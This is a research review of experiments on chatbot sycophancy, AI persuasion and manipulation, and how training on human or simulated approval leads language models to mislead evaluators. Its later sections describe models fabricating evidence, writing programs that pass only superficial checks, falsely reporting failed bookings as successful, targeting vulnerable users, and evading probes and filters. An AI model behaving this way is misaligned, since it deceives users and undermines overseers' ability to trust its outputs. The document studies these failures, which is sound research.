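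The narrowing appeared in 25 of the 30 tasks and was at least marginally significant in ten. The groups moved apart at a similar level of significance in only one task, a hypothetical purchase of coffee. The narrowing did not differ detectably between moral decisions and the others. It was greater among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

Few specialists expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's choices. Of these, 82% predicted that it would push the groups apart, and 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the actual one. Most of those who predicted any narrowing thought flattery would backfire. Only six researchers expected both that the chatbot would draw people together and that its flattery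 would push them apart.

The researchers also checked whether their chatbot was unusually restrained by sending 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the more flattering version. Since 2024, newer models have shown no clear trend toward more or less sycophancy. The check covers only first replies about economic decisions, so it doesn't show how the same models respond to a long story about a quarrel.

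### How much flattery people like

Preference data suggest that people often favour agreement, but rarely record a choice between versions that differ in flattery alone.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with each of three AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, in random order and without labels. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering AI, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen AI gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said that its advice was the most objective.

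These reasons make the preference look less like a mistake. Many people seem to have known the chatbot was flattering them and wanted it anyway. If so, letting users pick their chatbot's style would not reduce flattery.

In the experiment on decisions, people liked the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly less than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference was only marginally significant. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points, more than twice as much as flattery lowered it.

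The two results can both be true, because the ordinary chatbot already flattered people. Users may prefer moderate flattery to none but see no benefit in more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models are already near the level users like best. If so, user approval would keep chatbots moderately sycophantic without making them much more so.

The form of the flattery also seems to matter. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) describes an experiment with 224 people that varied whether a chatbot complimented users and whether it changed its position to match theirs. Changing its position made the chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust when it gave no compliments, but had the opposite effect when it did. The result is tentative because each of the four groups had only about 56 people. It suggests that people notice insincerity when a chatbot praises them while coming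 to agree with them, but miss it when the chatbot adopts their view without praise.

Flattery can also reduce trust when it produces mistakes that people can see. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, one group used a chatbot that agreed with false claims. They relied on it 58% of the time, and their trust in it fell during the task, while trust rose in the group that used an ordinary chatbot. People who ask a chatbot who was at fault in a quarrel have no comparable way to spot its mistakes.

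### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, and any of these might explain why flattery entrenched people in some and not in others.

| Experiment | Comparison | What people reported or decided | Result of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Critical AI | Feelings and intentions about a conflict | More sure of being in the right, less willing to make amends |
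| Ibrahim and colleagues (one conversation) | Neutral AI | Blame and perspective-taking in a conflict | No detectable change |
| Rathje and colleagues | Conversation about pets | Political opinions | More extreme and certain, but only when the chatbot had instructions to validate |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No conversation | 30 decisions, mostly paid | Choices drawn together by an ordinary chatbot, unchanged by a more sycophantic one |

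The choice of comparison probably explains much of the difference in results. The largest effects come from experiments that compare a flattering chatbot with a critical one. Ordinary or moderately flattering chatbots did little to entrench people's views when compared with a neutral AI or no relevant conversation. But if people take neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, a comparison with a neutral AI will understate the effect of flattery, and only a control group that uses no AI avoids this problem.

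A chatbot may also have less to contribute in personal conflicts. It can explain tax bands to someone estimating a tax bill, but in a quarrel it knows only what the user has told it, so it has little information to offset its own flattery. People have more pride at stake in a quarrel, too. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm in matters that touch people's identity. It did no detectable harm in their moral tasks, but those involved strangers and small sums.

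Saying that one will not apologise is easier than leaving a relationship damaged, and nobody checked later whether the participants apologised. Real payments give people a reason to think again before they act on a flattering answer. However, the stakes in the paid tasks were mostly a few dollars, and the researchers did not report whether paid and unpaid tasks gave different results, so this explanation is the least tested.

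The strength of the flattery is a more likely explanation. In the experiment on decisions, the narrowing was 0.22 when 62% of the chatbot's considerations supported the user, and 0.03 when 77% did. If we extrapolate in a straight line from only these two points, the narrowing would reach zero at about 80%, and above that level the chatbot would start to push people apart. The flattering AI in the real conflicts was presumably well above that level, since it almost never raised the other person's point of view.

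How strongly a chatbot flatters may also depend on the subject. Cheng and colleagues gave the conversations from their experiment to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and found that both endorsed the user at rates close to those of the deliberately flattering version. GPT-4o was also one of the two models behind the moderately sycophantic chatbot in the economic tasks. The same model may flatter people heavily about their quarrels and only moderately about their investments, in which case both sets of results could describe current chatbots correctly.

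### One experiment that could separate the explanations

A single experiment could test all four explanations if it varied the comparison, the subject, the consequences and the strength of flattery. Participants would bring an unresolved conflict and, before any conversation, rate how far they were in the right. The researchers would then randomly assign them to no conversation, a neutral AI, an ordinary chatbot, a strongly flattering one or a critical one. Participants would also make several economic decisions in their assigned condition, some for real money and some hypothetical.

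After the conversation about the conflict, participants would state their intentions and could then message the other person. A few weeks later, the researchers would ask both parties what had happened. Outside judges who had heard both sides would decide who was mainly at fault, so the researchers could tell justified from unjustified confidence.

| Explanation | What the experiment would find if it is right |
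|---|---|
| The comparison | In conflicts, people who talk to the flattering AI end up close to those with no conversation, and only the critic's group stands apart |
| The subject | The ordinary chatbot makes people surer of themselves in conflicts but draws their economic decisions together |
| Intentions versus actions | Stated intentions and hypothetical choices shift, while messages and paid choices do not |
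| The strength of flattery | The strongly flattering AI entrenches people in both subjects, and the ordinary chatbot in neither |

More than one explanation could be right, and the design would show how much each contributes. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 for the five conditions. They would need more to compare the effects across subjects. They would also have to take care with the critical AI, because it might lead some participants to send real apologies they did not owe.

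## Experiments on AI that sets out to persuade

A flattering chatbot agrees with the user, whatever the user's position. In other experiments, researchers gave a chatbot its own position and told it to persuade people. These experiments measure how much a conversation can change people's views. They don't measure what training on approval would produce, though one project also tested whether optimisation can increase the effect.

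### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 19 language models and 707 positions on political issues. The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, and there were 42,357 different people. All were UK adults recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies.

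Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The effect is the average difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Across all the conditions tested, it averaged 9.4 points.

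| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.1 | +2.9 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.9 | +3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining (predicted) | 10.6 | +1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | +0.4 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 |

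Larger models were clearly more persuasive among those the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way. Among commercial models, which companies train further by their own undisclosed methods, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power, so how a company trains a model after pretraining seems to matter more than its size.

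Giving the model personal information helped surprisingly little, never adding more than one point. The model received the person's initial rating and their reasons for it, and in some experiments also their age, education, ideology and party.

The researchers also assigned each conversation one of eight instructions at random. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible worked better than two techniques from political campaigning: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

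Some of the movement lasted. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, or three to four points.

### Selecting the replies that change minds

One part of the project closely resembles training on approval, except that the reward was a change of opinion. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with the person's ratings before and after.
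2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o as a reward model. It read a conversation up to a given point and predicted how much the person's belief would change.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the system sent the person the one with the highest score.

This is best-of-N selection repeated at each turn, so the persuading model did not change. On two open-source models, a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, selection added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3, or about a third. The small version's effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

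On commercial models, selection added only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. The gain was 0.80 in the last experiment, which used 20 candidates, and zero in the one before. The gain is probably small because these models write similar candidates. If the candidates' persuasiveness follows a normal distribution and the reward model predicts it perfectly, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical one, so selection gains little when the standard deviation is small.

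Hackenburg and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because all the candidates for a given reply came from the same instruction. The reward model could pick the best story or the best set of facts, but it could not switch between the two approaches.

They also fine-tuned the open-source models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This had no significant effect on persuasion (+0.26 points) but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. Selection by the reward model, which predicted belief change and had no separate score for truth, lowered that share by 2.22 points. The fall is small, but it comes from a randomised comparison, and nobody had told the models to be less accurate.

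The accuracy figures depend on a version of GPT-4o with web search, which rated 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated strongly with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.84, where 1 is perfect).

### Many facts, some of them false

Other ways of making models more persuasive reduced their accuracy more. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, it made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Only 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. The researchers also used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and selection. Those conversations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and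 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Across the eight instructions, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, which made its claims less accurate but did not make it more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive.

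The most plausible explanation is that people in a conversation can't check two dozen claims as they arrive. They count each claim that looks relevant as a reason, so a false claim persuades them about as well as a true one. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of ones it knows well and start adding worse ones.

The number of claims can't fully explain the gain. Selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open-source models, which at 0.3 points per claim would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must also have selected for something else that persuades people, and nobody has established what it was.

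The instruction to use facts also doesn't help every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer models, in experiments in the United States. In the first experiment, it made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 and made Gemini 2.5 Flash somewhat more persuasive. It made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, reducing the model's effect on the share of people taking its side from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The link between facts and persuasion may therefore depend on how a model uses the facts.

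### Manipulative tactics against plainer argument

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices that could harm the person making them. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems that were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might be a likely scam, or cheap at first but tied to an expensive subscription.

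People rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden goal and earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

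| Switched to a harmful option | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial problems | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, which would narrow the gap but leave it large.)

The list of tactics did not increase the rate of harmful switches. The comparison does not test manipulation against honest argument, because the second assistant was hardly honest. It had the person's personality scores and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities before replying. The stakes were also imaginary, and because the products had no brands, people had little information beyond a short description and the assistant's advice.

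A much larger project came closer to separating the two. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, whereas rational persuasion works through evidence the person can weigh. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then did one of three things:

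- read cards that favoured one side;
- talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent information;
- talked to Gemini 3 Pro with the same hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They learned only at the end that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

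Instructing the model to manipulate changed its behaviour much more than its effect on people. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% without the instruction. On policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. On investments, the manipulative version more often strengthened a view that people already leaned towards, but it was no better at reversing views or getting people to stake their bonus.

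Health was the main exception. The manipulative version reversed more people's preferences there than the plainer version or the cards did, and the plainer version was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health made the model dull, and participants did find it more repetitive. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other people.

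Within the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups and raising doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and they were not corrected for the number of tests. A model may well appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

Manipulative tactics made the AI more persuasive in some cases, but most of the effect did not depend on them. A count of manipulative phrases is therefore a poor warning sign for developers, because a model can influence people strongly while using few of them. A model's success in one subject or country is also a poor guide to its success in another. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the United States in almost every comparison.

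### Human persuaders and real audiences

These effects are less impressive if human persuaders can match them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI directly with human persuaders or human-written messages. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which is practically zero and could easily be due to chance.

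The results behind this average varied widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the subject and the format together explained about four-fifths of the variation, but they had only 12 estimates, so that figure could easily be too high. Their search ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3, so the average describes older models.

In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video in which a person made the case. On the minimum wage, the chatbot raised support by 13.6 points and the video by 5.9, although the video figure comes from an earlier experiment because a technical fault left the video blank in this one. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and were not interactive, whereas a typical chatbot conversation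 ran to seven turns and about 600 words from the AI. The experiment shows that a chatbot conversation persuades people more than an advert does, which a campaign would want to know, but it doesn't show that AI argues better than a person would in the same conversation.

All these figures come from people who agreed to take part in a study, usually for pay. Participants in the British experiments had earned their fee after two turns but chose to continue, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot in ordinary life.

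The effects may also be smaller when people's minds are more firmly made up. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris to likely Trump voters. After about six minutes, the voters had moved 3.9 points towards Harris. That could matter in a close election if it lasted and enough people had such conversations, but it is far from changing most people's votes.

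### Persuasion that corrects false beliefs

Persuasion by AI does not always leave people worse off. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false, so this experiment, unlike those on politics, can roughly show whether people's beliefs became more accurate. The table shows the change in belief on a 100-point scale.

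| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI was not instructed to be accurate, arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage, but did make very large changes in belief more common. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

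Instructing the model to be accurate cut the misleading effect by more than half and left the corrective effect about the same. The misleading effect shrank partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. Even without the accuracy instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory that the researchers had told it to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

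Even in the conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, people who were told by the AI that a conspiracy was real came to believe in it more. The model chose suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them. A reward that penalised only false statements would not discourage this.

The effect was easy to reverse, at least immediately. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to below its starting level. Chatbot users seldom get such a correction, and the experiment does not show how well one would work weeks later.

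A chatbot's ability to correct people also depends on their trust in it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. Such suspicion could protect people from a misleading chatbot, but it would also make them less likely to accept accurate corrections.

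### Changing an opinion and winning a good rating

In the experiments with a reward model, the system learned from people's reactions which replies would change their political opinions, and sending those replies shifted new people's opinions further. This is strong evidence that developers can optimise an effect on people. But a change in someone's political opinion doesn't show that they judged the output to be good. Someone who becomes more favourable to a tax may still have found the chatbot's answer pushy.

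In the conspiracy experiments with GPT-4o, people preferred the misleading AI to the corrective one, even though both moved beliefs by about the same amount. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the corrective AI) and found the misleading AI more informative and collaborative. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite for all four experiments combined, which conflicts with the paper's abstract and discussion. The figures for the two experiments with unconstrained GPT-4o support the abstract.

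Costello and colleagues suggest that people found the misleading AI more collaborative because they had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so the misleading AI affirmed their judgement while the corrective AI challenged it. If so, the misleading AI scored higher partly because it agreed with people, which also wins approval in preference data. In that case, an honest AI that changed people's minds just as effectively would still have scored lower.

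Sabour and colleagues also reported people's impressions of the assistant in the experiment on harmful choices. With emotional problems, 86.4% of people found the assistant with a hidden goal helpful, almost the same as the 87.1% for the assistant that really tried to help. With financial problems, the figures were 86.8% and 97.5%. When the researchers added the list of tactics, approval fell to between 75% and 79%, and 29% of people with financial problems mentioned signs of a hidden motive. Approval therefore fell little when the assistant gave harmful advice, and fell further when it openly used tactics. Training a model on such ratings would discourage obvious manipulation somewhat, but would do much less to discourage bad advice given politely.

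This is an inference from ratings of models that were told to mislead. The participants also had a different task from raters who produce training data, so researchers have to train a model on raters' verdicts to find out whether approval itself teaches it to convince raters of wrong answers.

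## What happens when models are trained on human approval

In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues trained two small language models with RLHF on tasks that have answer keys, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training. People accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models. The paper became a standard citation for the claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead, but other researchers later found serious faults in how the team had trained the reading-comprehension models.

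### Reading questions and computer programs

The reading task gave evaluators a 5,000-token passage, two possible answers and a three-minute limit. The wrong answer was always the one that had received the most votes from earlier readers. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult programming problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

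For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork. Most said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Both groups judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing which version of the model had written each output.

The researchers used three rewards:

- **Task-specific reward for reading:** a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier experiment.
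- **General reward for reading:** a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.
- **Reward for programming:** one point for any program that passed the two easiest tests.

For the third reward, the researchers used two simple tests per program instead of a reward model, because they had too few human verdicts on programs to train one. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

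| Change after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

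The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each reading question has only one wrong option, so both versions argued for the same answer and only their arguments differed.

Evaluators were no less careful with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original (558 seconds against 540). Most evaluators made more errors, not just a few gullible ones. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and nine of the ten programmers. With so few programmers, that last result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

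The researchers also tested true correctness as the reward. The model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

### How the errors became harder to catch

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The original also contradicted itself, for instance by defending answer A at the start and answer B by the end. After RLHF, the model's arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with fabricated statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

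The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, usually three to five, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests instead of following the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the original's passed 58.3%, yet evaluators recognized only the original's as wrong.

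Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of wrongdoing. An earlier team had used this method on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. The method scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

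The researchers conclude that detectors developed on deliberately misleading models may fail on models that become misleading by accident. This may be because a sleeper agent has learned two distinct modes of behaviour, which a probe can tell apart. A model whose ordinary mistakes have become harder to spot may have no such internal difference between its right and wrong answers.

### The faults in the reading experiment

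Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran it, they found that about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. Even the pre-RLHF model, which the original team had published, answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

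They traced this behaviour to two faults. During RLHF, the code cut every story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the questions. The model therefore had to guess on most questions, and always choosing the same letter is right about half the time.

The second fault was that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. They could not check a quotation or tell which answer was right, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. Because of these two faults, the model could raise its reward by sounding more convincing but not by being right more often.

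Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward and made three main changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of after.

| Version of the reading experiment | Accuracy before RLHF | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% |
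| Rerun with full stories and the newer model | 49% | 72% |

The reward rose in both versions, but in the rerun accuracy rose too. To test the effect of the missing text, the researchers also reintroduced both faults while keeping the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full stories.

In this last version, too, reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. Chandna and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result was fragile, since it disappeared with a different model and prompt even when the faults remained. But their criterion required reward to rise while accuracy fell, and accuracy in the original experiment fell by only about two points. A model whose accuracy stays near chance while its reward rises could still be learning to make its errors more convincing.

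The rerun has two larger limits. It tested only one of the three rewards, because each training run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. The team also did not repeat the human study. The model was still wrong on 28% of questions after the corrected training, and nobody has checked whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. The critics have not retrained the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

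### The reply, and what survives

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that raters with little time cannot check every answer against a long document, so a reward model that doesn't see the document imitates realistic, weak supervision. They also said that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still describe the result as unintended because they neither instructed the model to deceive anyone nor rewarded it for doing so.

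The argument about weak supervision is partly convincing, because someone reading 250 words a minute gets through only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But judges in the earlier experiments the team cites as precedent had other help, such as a tool that marked whether a quotation appeared in the story. The argument also doesn't justify cutting the story for the model being trained. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document will normally give it the document, and would probably notice if the model always answered with the same letter. The paper described its method as standard RLHF and mentioned neither choice.

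The finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models is still valid, but the faults in the training change its explanation. The reading experiment shows that when a model cannot find the right answer and the reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can produce more convincing errors. It does not show that RLHF has this effect when the model has the information it needs, and the rerun suggests that answering correctly is then the easier way to earn reward.

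The programming result is stronger, because most problems fitted within the limit and the reward had a realistic weakness. However, the study used ten evaluators, and the researchers designed the reward to resemble human approval instead of learning it from people's verdicts. The result is reasonable evidence that training a model against superficial checks leads it to write programs that pass such checks.

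Conditions like those in the reading experiment also arise when people ask chatbots about things that neither the model nor a rater can establish, such as how a court will rule or whether a symptom will pass. A model can gain little reward by being more accurate on such questions, and the experiment gives some reason to expect that training will make it more persuasive instead.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

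*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied feedback from users instead of paid raters. (Carroll also worked on the re-examination, which criticized the evidence but not the general concern.) The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. It talked with simulated users, whose reactions came from another language model. The researchers used the conversations that these users especially liked or disliked as training examples, and repeated the cycle several times.

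The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits this kind of feedback because it needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each conversation, not a comparison between two answers. The researchers tested it in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
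| Help with a booking | A conversation with no mention that the booking had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user tried it and had a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

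In the first version of the therapy setting, every simulated user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic because many people would rather hear a difficult truth. The researchers therefore made most users independent-minded and only a few gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model still learned to give it to them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The model could distinguish the two groups from background information in the prompt, even in a version that did not describe anyone as gullible.

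The mathematics of RLHF helps explain why such a small group was enough. The ideal solution adjusts the answers to each prompt using only the rewards for that prompt. If the prompt reveals which kind of user is asking, the 98% who dislike harmful encouragement don't affect the answers the other 2% get. In practice, having so few of these users gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward.

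Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target in this way. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Safety measures that missed or displaced the harm

The team first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. But the model scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could conclude that the safety training had worked. Even before the safety examples were added, the tests were poor at detecting the problem. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference.

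They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no variant worked best in every case. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage the user from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This also avoids admitting an error, and it is harder for a filter to detect.

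To see how the trained model would justify its behaviour, the researchers let it write out its reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the model almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. The training had not used written reasoning, so the change in the model's answers had carried over to its explanations. Such explanations may not show what produces an answer, and the researchers do not treat them as proof of intent.

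### How much weight simulated users can bear

The experiments show how training on a given pattern of feedback changes a model, but the researchers wrote that pattern themselves. The experiments therefore don't show how often real users would reward the same behaviour, which probably differs between settings.

The booking setting relies on the fewest assumptions. Even users who aren't gullible may be pleased to hear that a booking succeeded if they can't see that it failed, and they may click thumbs-up before they find out. The harmful-advice setting relies on the most assumptions, because the simulated users who tried something harmful always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues call this unrealistic, but argue that a model could still learn to single out the people for whom it is true.

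In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users and was also the starting point for the assistant, so the assistant was trained to get approval from a copy of the original model. Real people would presumably have been less predictable.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulated users match real people. They had 530 people from 52 countries compare four chatbots, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in roughly the same order as the real participants. But they predicted individual people's preferences poorly, varied much less than the real participants, and were more influenced by an answer's position on the screen. They also raised different topics, and their feedback over several turns followed different patterns.

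This suggests that simulations predict the broad direction of an effect more reliably than its size or how individuals react. The finding that a model can single out 2% of users depends on individual differences, and the two groups were easier to tell apart in the simulation than they would be in real life. A real model would have to recognise vulnerable users from scattered hints and inconsistent clicks, which should slow its learning.

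An experiment on real people would be hard to justify, since the researchers would have to reward a chatbot for encouraging addiction in people vulnerable to it. Other studies are also limited to simulated users. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), for example, trains a therapist chatbot on simulated users' satisfaction scores.

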